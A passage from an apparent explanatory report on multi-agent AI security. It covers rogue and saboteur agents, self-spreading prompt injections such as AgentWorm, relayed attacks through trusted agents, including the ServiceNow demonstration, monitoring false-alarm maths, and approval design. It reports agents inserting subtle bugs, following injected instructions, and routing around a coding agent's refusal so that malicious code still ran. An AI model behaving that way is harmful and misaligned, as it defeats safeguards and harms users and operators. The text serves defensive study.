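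The rule about the earliest mistake is a convention, and Chen and colleagues use a different one. They look for when failure became inevitable, taking into account which agent was supposed to catch errors. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent misses it, they hold the checker responsible, because the run was recoverable until then. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the agent that invented the fact would be responsible. The same log can therefore have a different answer in each benchmark, even when everyone agrees on what happened.

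Experts who share a definition also disagree. Before discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* resolves such cases by consensus, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) preserves the disagreement, on the view that a failure can have more than one reasonable explanation. The second approach is more honest for an accountability process, since a single label would hide a dispute that the parties are likely to raise.

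Blame also depends on factors such as who had a duty to check, what they could have known and whether they had the authority to act differently, which neither definition includes. Both definitions can identify only a component of the system. In the invoice fraud, that might be the reading agent or an agent that should have checked its report, but not the fraudster who wrote the hidden instructions or the manager who let the payment agent pay large claims without a second approval.

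In the benchmarks, someone has also already noticed the failure, the log is genuine, and each entry names the agent that really acted. Much of this is in doubt in a repudiation case. If an attacker used a stolen token to act as the payment agent, even a method with perfect accuracy on Who&When would still name the payment agent.

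## How does one rogue agent harm the others, and how is it caught?

A rogue agent does much of its harm through agents that work normally, because they accept its reports, take on its tasks or repeat its instructions. In experiments with coding teams, adding agents that check and correct the work removed most of the damage from a single saboteur. Identifying the saboteur is harder because harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

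### Planted, compromised and misaligned agents

In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker exploits weak access controls to create a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials, then uses it to extract data or make unauthorised transactions. The rogue agent would not be on a register of approved agents, so the other agents could reject its messages if they checked the register first.

An attacker can also compromise an agent that the organisation installed. Prompt injection may divert the agent for a single task, while poisoned memory can affect it in later sessions. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also describe a backdoor, hidden behaviour built into a model's weights, that lets agents running on the same model exchange covert signals. A register does not help in these cases, because the agent is on it and holds the right credentials.

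An agent can exceed its authority without any attacker. In an example from Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, agents have partly conflicting objectives, and one jailbreaks another that is supposed to check its work. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) uses "rogue" more loosely, for agents whose uncertainty could make the whole team fail. An operator has reason to detect such an agent even if it never exceeds its permissions.

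### How the harm reaches other agents

The simplest way for a rogue agent to harm other agents is to send them a false message. In OWASP's scenario of the impersonated approver, the payment agent works as designed but still pays the fraudulent claims, because its job is to pay whatever the approver has passed. Signed messages would expose the impostor, but they would not help if the attacker had compromised the approver itself, because its false approvals would carry a valid signature.

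Rogue agents can also flood a system with requests, which requires no false statements. In OWASP's scenario, several rogue agents generate so many task requests that they exhaust the system's computing resources and delay critical decisions. In the expense system, they might send thousands of ordinary receipts to the policy-checking agent, so that its answers arrive too late. If the designers allowed payments to proceed when a check timed out, those payments would go through unchecked. OWASP recommends a quota for each agent, but ten agents that each stay within their quotas can still overload a system, so the system also needs a limit on their combined total.

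In OWASP's "infectious backdoor" scenario, malicious logic spreads through a financial system until transaction approval is compromised throughout. The logic sits in an agent's reasoning and travels as text, so it is closer to a prompt injection that copies itself than to a backdoor in a model's weights. For related scenarios, OWASP refers readers to *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (2025). That survey lists the evaluation of memory and agent interactions among the research gaps, so the reference makes the scenario plausible but doesn't establish how often it would succeed.

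Shared memory can prolong the harm after the rogue agent is removed, so the operator also has to find everything it wrote for the other agents to read. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, concludes that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads, and that undoing the damage is much harder than with a single agent.

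### Experiments with one faulty agent

The early measurements used models that are now old. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, placed one faulty agent in each of six multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They created faulty agents in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote the agent's role description so that the agent would make hard-to-notice mistakes while otherwise doing its job. In the second, the researchers intercepted the agent's messages and inserted errors, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences.

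Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent oversees others. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. Their paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical systems, of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

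The systems also differed in more than structure. Huang and colleagues tested only two systems of each structure, and they tested one linear and one flat system only on coding, where faults did the most damage. Scores fell by an average of 22.6% in coding but 4.7% in translation. In both systems where the researchers compared the faulty agent's position, corrupting an agent that set the tasks lowered coding scores more than corrupting the agent that wrote the code.

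In one linear system, an agent whose role had been rewritten to make it a saboteur cut the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3. Two remedies, tested together, raised the score to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. One told every agent to challenge what it received, and the other added an inspector to correct messages.

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, a follow-up from June 2026, suggests that linear systems did badly mainly because nobody corrected the work. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues built a linear coding team and told its engineer agent to insert subtle bugs. They gave the team 164 Python problems, using ten open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. In one version, the engineer's code was final. In the other, a reviewing agent reported problems and a fixing agent could rewrite the code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with four of the models.

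| Model | Honest engineer, no fixer | Saboteur, no fixer | Saboteur, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 91.5 | 70.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 97.6 | 43.9 | 97.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 84.1 | 60.4 | 81.1 |

Larger models sabotaged more competently, but they were also better at repairing the damage. Every agent in a run used the same model, so the fixer succeeded without being more capable than the saboteur.

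The result is limited because the saboteur did not adapt to the reviewer, the tasks were short, and only the engineer was compromised. A compromised fixer would have made the final changes, with no later agent to correct them. McAllister and colleagues call the behaviour of models above 100 billion parameters the most pressing open question. Repairing a bug also does not show whether the engineer was malicious or careless, so this control can prevent harm without catching the rogue agent.

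Correction probably works best when an agent can work out the right answer itself. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups of seven agents, some of them malicious. On maths problems, the groups kept a reliable consensus in most network structures with as many as six malicious agents. On a safety test, they did well only in some well-connected structures. The maths result may partly reflect how weakly the malicious agents defended their wrong answers, since one honest agent could not outvote six that held firm. Approving a payment also differs from solving a maths problem, because an agent cannot establish that a supplier exists by reasoning about the invoice.

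### Instructions that spread between agents

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested prompt injections that copy themselves from agent to agent. The attacker places the injection in one document. The agent that reads it follows the instructions and repeats them in its output, and the next agent reads that output and does the same. Agents with different tools can then carry out different parts of an attack; for example, one retrieves customer data and another sends it out.

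The attack was tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o using poisoned e-mails, PDFs and web pages. It succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history than when they shared all of it, because a single agent that failed to copy the text stopped the attack from spreading. GPT-4o was better at recognising attacks than GPT-3.5, but once compromised it carried out the malicious task more accurately.

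Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the instruction reached every agent in a town of 10 by turn 4.7 and in a town of 20 by turn 6.3. This spread depended on the infected text also manipulating the model that rated how important each memory was. Without that manipulation, the infection died out after three turns.

Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced the attack's success by only 5%. Combining these labels with special symbols that marked text from other agents stopped every attack in the test. But Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones can bypass such defences.

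Later work shows that splitting a job among agents sometimes blocks an attack. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reports two attacks that succeeded against a single GPT-4o agent in 36.7% and 66.7% of attempts but never against any of three multi-agent systems. It then presents an attack designed for multi-agent systems, so splitting the job offers less protection against an attacker who plans for it.

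*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used self-copying instructions to attack agents on an isolated network. The agents ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source framework with more than 40,000 active instances. An agent counted as infected if the instructions survived a restart, ran again automatically and passed to other agents. Across 2,250 trials with five language models, 63% of attacks succeeded, rising to 82% when the instructions arrived in an add-on from the framework's marketplace. Infections travelled up to five steps from agent to agent, and they weakened mainly because models reworded the text as they passed it on.

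OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely, but the researchers found almost no public configurations that used the effective controls. The weakness isn't limited to OpenClaw, since an adapted version of the worm achieved comparable infection rates on a separately developed framework. The experiment does not show that such a worm has spread outside the laboratory.

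*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes instructions that pass between different frameworks through stored files, and points out that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems. Ordinary integrity controls mainly restrict who can change a file. An agent that only reads a poisoned file may still follow the instructions in it, so the operator also has to control what each agent reads.

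*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes for prompt injection in a six-agent system and found that four architectural defences cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The remaining risk matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 4.2% chance of success, an attacker would more likely than not succeed within 17 attempts.

### How monitoring identifies a rogue agent

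Behavioural monitoring compares an agent's actions with its role and past conduct. OWASP's warning signs include an unexpected change of role, an unusually high rate of system changes, contradictory decisions in similar cases, and an action that one agent refused but another later approved. Detecting the last sign requires both agents' records, because each decision may look normal on its own.

A monitor can also use signals from inside the model. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* used simple classifiers on measures such as entropy, which is high when a model is unsure and spreads its probability over many possible actions. When the classifier flagged an agent, the system intervened before the agent could mislead the others, which substantially improved teamwork in two simulated environments. This method suits accidents better than attacks, because a saboteur following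 clear instructions may be confident in its actions.

Trust scores summarise an agent's record. OWASP suggests flagging agents whose scores drop suddenly after repeated validation failures or unauthorised actions, but gives no formula. A simple score would be the share of an agent's past outputs that passed later checks. An agent could earn an excellent score by processing 10,000 small claims correctly, just before its first large fraud. A high score might justify fewer checks on small claims, but it should not exempt a large payment from checks.

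Monitoring agents one at a time can miss harm that several agents carry out together. According to *Who's the Mole?* (2025), conventional language-model moderators often miss malicious behaviour distributed in this way. Some newer defences therefore examine the whole network. G-Safeguard, for example, looks for unusual patterns in the graph of which agents communicate with each other and removes suspicious parts of it. *INFA-Guard* (2026) also monitors agents it has classified as benign, which makes sense when malicious instructions spread between agents, because a benign agent may be infected later.

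These defences have rarely been tested against attackers who understand and adapt to them, a gap Baek and colleagues found across the studies they reviewed. Detection rates measured on known attacks may therefore be too optimistic.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would sound very accurate.

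On an average day, the monitor raises $10 \times 0.95 = 9.5$ real alarms and $999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000$ false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When a test looks for something rare enough, most of its positive results are false even if the test is good. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing every alarm would take 84 hours a day, the full-time work of ten or eleven people. Reviewers who dismiss a hundred false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss the real ones too. OWASP treats overwhelmed reviewers as a separate threat (T10) because an attacker can overload them deliberately.

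Even a monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would raise the share of real alarms only to about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of the original.

### Do risk tiers and combined signals solve the problem?

People may not need to review every alarm. OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals and using trust scores to decide which cases people see first. A security team could also alert a person only when two monitors agree.

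The effect depends on where the harm occurs and how often the monitors make the same mistake. In the table, high-risk actions are 1% of the total and include eight of the ten harmful ones. Each monitor has the error rates given above. "Shared errors" means the second monitor also flags 20% of the harmless actions the first wrongly flagged. In every row with two monitors, both catch a harmful action about 90% of the time.

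| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, all actions | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| One monitor, high-risk actions only | 10 | 7.6 | 43% |
| Two monitors, independent errors, all actions | 1 | 9.0 | 90% |
| Two monitors, shared errors, all actions | 200 | 9.0 | 4% |
| Two monitors, shared errors, high-risk actions only | 2 | 7.2 | 78% |

Risk tiers make the workload manageable, even with a mediocre second monitor. However, nobody promptly reviews the harmful actions that fall outside the high-risk tier. In this example there are only two of these a day, but an attacker who learns the tiers can choose actions that look minor. Changing a supplier's address or writing a note to shared memory may cause a large loss later, and AgentWorm spread through routine messages.

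Combining signals from several monitors helps only if the monitors fail for different reasons. Two language models reading the same log are likely to misunderstand some of the same unusual but harmless requests. A better second signal would come from another source, such as checking whether the bank details match the supplier's contract.

A team can also count alarms by agent. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and one rogue agent takes all ten harmful actions. An honest agent would trigger one false alarm a day on average. If false alarms were independent, fewer than one honest agent a day would trigger six or more, while the rogue agent almost certainly would. In practice, an honest agent can trigger several false alarms together, for example when it starts the year-end accounts. Counting also fails to catch an agent that makes one large fraudulent payment, or ten infected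 agents that take one harmful action each.

The reply is therefore convincing for payments, deletions and permission changes, where designers can identify the dangerous action in advance. It is much weaker for harm that builds up through ordinary messages. For high-risk actions, a team can also rely less on detection, since a payment limit works even when nobody knows which agent is rogue.

### Quarantine, revocation and return

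Once an alarm is credible, OWASP advises isolating the suspect agent along with its memory and communication history, immediately restricting its access to the network and other systems, and reducing its permissions until someone has reviewed the case. Each step addresses a different way the harm could continue, though OWASP gives no measurements of how well they work.

Revocation means cancelling the agent's credentials. Stopping the program is not enough, because an attacker who copied the agent's access token could keep using it. The operator also has to cancel any authority the agent delegated to others, or a second agent could continue a fraudulent task with credentials that are still valid.

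Restarting a compromised agent may not remove the attacker's instructions. In *AgentWorm*, these instructions sat in a configuration file that the agent loaded at the start of every session, so a restart would run them again. The operator needs to restore the agent's memory and configuration from a version saved before the compromise, then check every agent that received its output. Dividing agents into isolated sub-teams reduces this work. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that isolation keeps a local failure from destabilising the whole system, although the summaries passed between levels can lose information.

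Quarantine can also do harm. Suspending the payment agent stops legitimate payments, and a monitor that raised 1,000 false alarms a day could shut down much of the company if every alarm triggered a quarantine. An attacker might also provoke alarms about an honest agent to get it removed. It is therefore better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal might delay one payment, while several strong ones would justify cutting the agent off. AgentXposed, another defence that *INFA-Guard* uses for comparison, can either guide a suspect agent back to its task or isolate it completely.

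A blocked agent may also return under a new identity. OWASP advises operators to track such attempts but does not explain how. Trust scores don't help detect them, because the new identity has no bad record. An operator can check whether the new agent shares a machine, registering account or pattern of requests with the blocked one, but an attacker can easily change many of these. Making new identities harder to obtain and less useful at first is probably more effective. If a named employee has to register each agent, and new agents start without permission to move money, an attacker who returns under a new identity has to get past both restrictions before making another payment.

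## How do people attack a system through the trust between its agents?

A person who cannot get an agent to do something directly may succeed by sending the request through another agent. To the agent with the authority to act, the request then looks like a routine message from a known source. In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, this worked on some models that refused the same request from a user. It helps to limit what agents can pass on and what the receiving agent can do. Verifying the sender's identity doesn't help, because the sender is genuine.

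### The confused deputy

A confused deputy uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, as in the earlier GitHub example. The term goes back to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In OWASP's example, an agent is allowed to run high-privilege database queries but does not properly check who is asking, so an attacker can use it to run queries that the database would otherwise refuse.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem in terms of permissions. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs, so that $(s, t) \in R$ means $s$ may access resource $t$. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses $t$ for a user even though

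$$(\text{user}, t) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{agent}, t) \in R.$$

For example, an employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent does because it performs administrative work there. The agent should apply the employee's permissions instead of its own and refuse.

This definition covers a user who asks for too much, but not an outsider who hides a request in material that somebody else's agent will read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces such a request through a multi-agent system. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out that the user authorised only reading. The payment goes through with a valid credential. The payment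 service can verify who called it but cannot tell that the request came from an e-mail and exceeded what the user had authorised.

The user might well have permission to make payments, and then checking her permissions would not stop this one. The system also needs to know what she authorised for this task, and the orchestrator dropped that information at the handover.

### How unchecked assumptions add up

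This mistake can happen at every handover between agents. If a request passes through three agents on its way to the payment agent, the first may leave the checking to a later agent, while the others treat the request as already checked. The payment agent then receives a request that appears to have passed three checks, although no agent has checked it. Adding a fourth agent that also skips the check would make the request look safer but would not reduce the risk.

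*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this partly to training, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Another agent's instructions also arrive as a prompt, so the receiving agent tends to treat them as approved.

Agents may also check each other's work less often as they gain experience together. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a team game and measured trust by how often an agent verified a teammate's work. The four more capable models checked a reliable partner about 60% to 85% less often than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games.

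Checking less was often sensible in this study. The agent that formed trust fastest and committed to its decisions earned the most in every scenario with adversity. The agent that never formed trust always came last, almost entirely because of a penalty for indecision. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by telling every agent to check everything. The study did not test attacks, but an attacker who can send a request through an agent with a good record is likely to face fewer checks.

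When one partner was unreliable, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro focused their checks on that partner, while Claude Opus and Sonnet rechecked the whole team. Rechecking everyone may work better against a relayed attack, since the agent that delivered the bad request may not be the one that first accepted it.

### OWASP's four scenarios

In OWASP's first scenario for human attacks (T14), one compromised agent falsely vouches for another in a security monitoring system that separates identity checks from access control. This separation normally forces an attacker to defeat two checks, but it adds little protection if the second agent accepts the first one's answer without verifying it.

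The second scenario is the delegation loop, in which a request goes back and forth between agents and grows each time. Suppose one agent manages project membership and another manages access to folders. The first accepts anyone who can open the project's folders, and the second opens more folders to any member. Someone who starts with access to one minor folder could become a member, gain access to more folders and then qualify for a more senior role. Both agents follow their rules, but each relies on a decision by the other that depended on its own earlier one.

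In the third scenario, task saturation, an attacker keeps sending high-priority tasks so that security agents have no time for real threats. This resembles the flooding by rogue agents described earlier, except that a person supplies the tasks and honest agents may forward them. A quota on the forwarding agent alone would therefore restrict everyone who uses that agent, while the attacker could continue through another one.

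In the fourth scenario, approval forgery, a fraudster exploits inconsistencies between agents' biometric or authentication checks. Each agent approves an identity that would fail if all the evidence were checked together. For example, one agent might compare a customer's face with the photograph on an identity card, while another confirms that the card number belongs to a real customer. A card with the fraudster's photograph and somebody else's number would pass both checks.

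OWASP gives no success rates for these scenarios. The available experiments mostly test a simpler attack, in which one agent passes on a harmful request and another carries it out.

### False error reports

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The attacker controlled only the content of a file or web page that a user asked the system to open. This content imitated an error message, and the agent that read it passed it on. The orchestrator tried to solve the apparent problem by giving other agents more work, and one of them ran the attacker's code. Outside the laboratory, this code would have given the attacker remote control of the user's computer.

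The table shows how often the attack succeeded from a web page, as a percentage of about 60 runs for each combination. The last row shows how often the systems ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly.

| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen with Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 |
| AutoGen with Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 |
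| AutoGen with fixed turns | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| CrewAI | 62 | 43 | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 |
| Direct request, average | 0 | 6 | 37 | 41 |

The difference is clearest for GPT-4o, which never complied with the direct request, although the systems built on it ran the code in 58% to 90% of attacks. The pattern is weaker for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In three of its four set-ups, the attack succeeded less often than the direct request did. Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64%, but averaging their rates for individual models gives higher figures in four of the five set-ups.

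They also tried three existing templates for indirect prompt injection, which almost never worked. This suggests that imitating an error was much more effective than those templates, but it doesn't show that multi-agent systems resist prompt injection in general.

Some attacks succeeded even though an agent recognised the danger. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings beside the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version, with a comment not to execute it, and another agent executed it. Orchestrators are meant to work around failures, and these systems treated a safety refusal as another failure. A designer could instead make a safety refusal stop the whole task until a person has reviewed it.

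### Do models trust other agents more than users?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting an agent to install malware, using 18 models available in mid-2025. In the first test, the attacker asked the agent directly. In the second, the agent found the instructions hidden in a document it had retrieved. In the third, an agent that had read the document passed the command to a second agent with access to the computer's command line.

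| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden text in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The 100% failure rate is less striking than it seems, because they counted a model as vulnerable if it failed any of up to 18 runs. Fifteen models also failed both of the other tests, the direct request and the document. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document. Llama 4 was the only model that refused the direct request but accepted the command from another agent.

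The success rates for individual prompts are more informative. The most effective prompt delivered through the document worked on 78% of models, while the most effective one delivered through another agent worked on all of them. The second agent made the attack more reliable, but there are several possible reasons. Its assigned role was to execute whatever the first agent sent. It also received the command without the urgent, manipulative text used in the other tests, so it had fewer signs of an attack. Giving the same agent the same plain command from a user would help show whether the source mattered.

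Any of these explanations is a problem for a system designer. The first agent turned a suspicious document into an ordinary instruction, and the second agent could not see the original.

The agents also had only minimal standing instructions to work "efficiently and securely", without detailed security rules. Better instructions might have reduced the success rates. Both experiments used models that are now old, so these rates are not estimates for systems running on 2026 models.

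### A demonstration on ServiceNow

Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, demonstrated a similar attack on ServiceNow, a platform that businesses use to manage support tickets and other work. Its Now Assist agents can find other agents and ask them for help with a task.

Costello created a low-privilege user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to write hidden instructions into a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited a more powerful agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a protected ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. The agents could do this because they ran with the administrator's privileges. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the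 administrator role and to e-mail data out of the system.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The company's security team confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. According to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), Costello also called it expected behaviour under certain default settings rather than a bug in the AI.

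By default, ServiceNow put agents deployed to the same channel into one team and let them discover each other, often without users realising. The company's reply is reasonable in that customers could change these settings, but they had to know about the risk before they could remove it.

AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it benefits from drawing attention to such problems, but its main recommendations concern ServiceNow's own settings. The AI Agent Index classifies the finding as risk research rather than an incident, so the finding shows that the attack was possible but does not establish that criminals used it.

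### Limits on delegation and permissions

One way to stop such attacks is to prevent low-privilege agents from recruiting powerful ones. OWASP recommends blocking agents from delegating privileges to each other unless a predefined workflow explicitly allows it. AppOmni advises putting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. An attacker who hijacks the ticket-reading agent could then use only its team's tools, which limits the damage but does not prevent the hijacking.

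Designers must also ensure that authority does not grow as it passes along the chain. If the user authorised an orchestrator only to read invoices, the finance agent should also receive read-only authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how an agent can also get around the rules by launching a new agent that has a permission it lacks. A new agent should therefore never receive more authority than the agent that created it. Delegation tokens can carry these limits to the service that enforces them.

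OWASP also recommends checking that the user who submitted a request has permission for the action. In the salary example, the system would check the employee's access to the HR database before the agent runs the query. This check would also break a delegation loop if each agent looked at the person's original rights and ignored access gained earlier in the loop.

But this would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the administrator had started the task and was allowed to read the protected ticket. The system would have had to check whether categorising a ticket required copying another ticket into it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) addresses this by tying delegated authority to a purpose and checking a condition at run time before an action can execute. The purpose check is weaker when the purpose is stated broadly. "Categorise this ticket" excludes copying other tickets, but "resolve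 this customer's problem" could justify almost anything.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that in long-running chains, a change in permissions has to interrupt agents that are already working. Otherwise, an agent that checked for approval of a purchase at 9 a.m. might still pay at 1 p.m., even if a manager withdrew approval at noon. It also warns of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent supervising them.

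For the most sensitive tools, such as those that change records or send e-mails, AppOmni recommends supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action before it happens. Administrators also need to check a separate ServiceNow setting, off by default, that can force supervised tools to run without review.

### Why authentication does not stop a relayed request

In mutual authentication, two agents prove their identities to each other before they exchange messages. OWASP recommends it for all interactions between agents. It exposes an impostor that sends false approvals, and it can also stop an honest agent from sending confidential data to an impostor.

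Authentication can also help against a compromised agent that pretends to be another one. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a low-privilege agent that sends a forged message to a more powerful agent, which then carries out an unauthorised action. With authentication, the powerful agent would know who sent the message, but it would still need a rule that this sender may not request the action.

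Authentication offers much less protection when an attacker has fooled a genuine agent, because a valid signature does not prove that a user wanted the action or that the agent interpreted its input correctly. A bank has the same problem when a fraudster tricks a real employee into ordering a transfer.

The attacks on ServiceNow and in both experiments relied on genuine agents, so even perfect authentication between the agents would not have stopped any of the successful attacks. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) recommends evaluating a message's origin and integrity separately from its correctness, because an authentic, unmodified message can still be misleading.

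To recognise a relayed attack, the receiving agent needs to know where the instruction originally came from. "Pay this supplier" should carry a different label if it came from the user than if it came from an invoice. The ordinary software that loads the inputs should attach this label, since an agent that has mistaken an invoice for an instruction could easily mislabel it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) goes further and requires cryptographic evidence linking the authority at every step to a human's grant.

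In OWASP's scenario of false mutual authentication, the attacker exploits a different weakness by compromising the agents that check identities. It is safer to have conventional software verify cryptographic keys, because an attacker could persuade a language model to accept a false identity. A language model could still look for unusual behaviour, but it should not be able to overrule a failed key check.

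### Task segmentation and quotas

Task segmentation divides work so that an attacker who controls one agent can't use it to gain privileges through the others. OWASP combines this with role-based limits on which agents can communicate. In the expense system, the reading agent might be allowed to send the policy-checking agent a supplier, date and amount, but no free text, and would have no connection to the payment agent.

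Lupinacci and colleagues found some evidence that narrow roles help. They replaced the command line with a tool for testing network connections and tried the attacks on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The direct and document attacks still worked on all three models, but the attack through another agent failed because the receiving agent extracted only the network address it needed and ignored the rest.

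In this set-up, splitting the work between two agents was therefore safer than using one. The protection disappeared when the researchers gave the second agent a file-search tool that could also run other programs. A tool with a harmless name may still be powerful, so designers need to restrict everything it can do.

Narrow messages also have limits, because a reading agent can put a false amount in the correct field and no format rule will catch it. Segmentation can also make it easier to forge an approval if each agent sees only part of the evidence.

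Quotas limit the delay from task saturation. Suppose a security agent can process 100 tasks an hour, and an attacker submits 1,000 tasks marked urgent. A real alarm submitted next would wait ten hours. If each requester could submit only 20 urgent tasks an hour, the alarm would wait behind at most 20 of the attacker's tasks, or 12 minutes.

An attacker with 50 accounts could still submit 1,000 tasks. The operator can reduce this risk by reserving some of the security agent's capacity for alarms from trusted sensors and by limiting who may mark a task as urgent.

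### How much do multiple approvals help?

OWASP recommends requiring several agents to approve decisions critical to a workflow. For high-risk actions that change authentication, it recommends validation by two agents or a human. These checks add less protection if the approvers make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of three approvers wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests, and a request goes through only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the chance of accepting a bad request is

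$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1\%.$$

If all three always fail on the same requests, the chance is 10%, no better than with one approver. Most real systems probably fall somewhere between. Let $c$ be the share of bad requests on which the three approvers act as one, always reaching the same decision, and suppose that they judge the rest independently. The chance of accepting a bad request is then

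$$0.1c + 0.001(1-c).$$

| Share on which the approvers act as one | Bad requests accepted per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 109 |
| 20% | 208 |
| 50% | 505 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Even if the approvers' decisions are fully correlated on only a tenth of bad requests, they accept about eleven times as many bad requests as fully independent approvers would. An attacker can make this worse by choosing requests that exploit a weakness the approvers share.

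Three copies of the same language model are therefore a poor choice of approvers, even if each has a different role description. *AgentCity* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which all the agents that are supposed to check each other run on one compromised model. The agents' errors become almost perfectly correlated, so having several of them no longer helps. As with monitors, approvers should draw on different evidence. One could check the supplier's contract while another asks the employee whether she ordered the goods.

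Human approvers can fail together too. Nguyen and colleagues describe systems that route requests among several reviewers, each of whom assumes the others will catch any problem. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully when one workflow produces five separate approval requests. Some systems automatically approve a request if nobody answers in time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend rejecting or escalating unanswered requests instead. These threats come from a list they compiled with AI assistance, which doesn't include measured failure rates.

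Requiring unanimous approval also blocks more legitimate work. If each of three approvers wrongly rejects 5% of good requests and their errors are independent, about 14% of good requests will be rejected. Requiring only two approvals would reduce this to 0.7%, but it would raise the share of bad requests accepted from 0.1% to 2.8%. A company might reasonably require unanimity for a £100,000 payment and a single approval for a train ticket.

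These calculations assume that every approver judges the whole request. In the approval-forgery scenario, one agent checks the photograph and another checks the card number. Even if both checks are completely accurate, the forgery can succeed, because neither agent checks whether the photograph and the number belong to the same person. At least one approver needs to see all the evidence together.

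## What makes a record of agents' actions hard to alter?

A log is hard to alter unnoticed when each entry depends on all the earlier ones and someone outside the operator's control holds proof of the log's latest state. OWASP asks for agents' logs to be cryptographically signed and immutable, but a signature cannot stop an attacker from deleting a file. Cryptography lets a checker discover the deletion afterwards, which is why engineers call such logs tamper-evident. It protects only what enters the log, so it preserves false entries and cannot restore missing ones.

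### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

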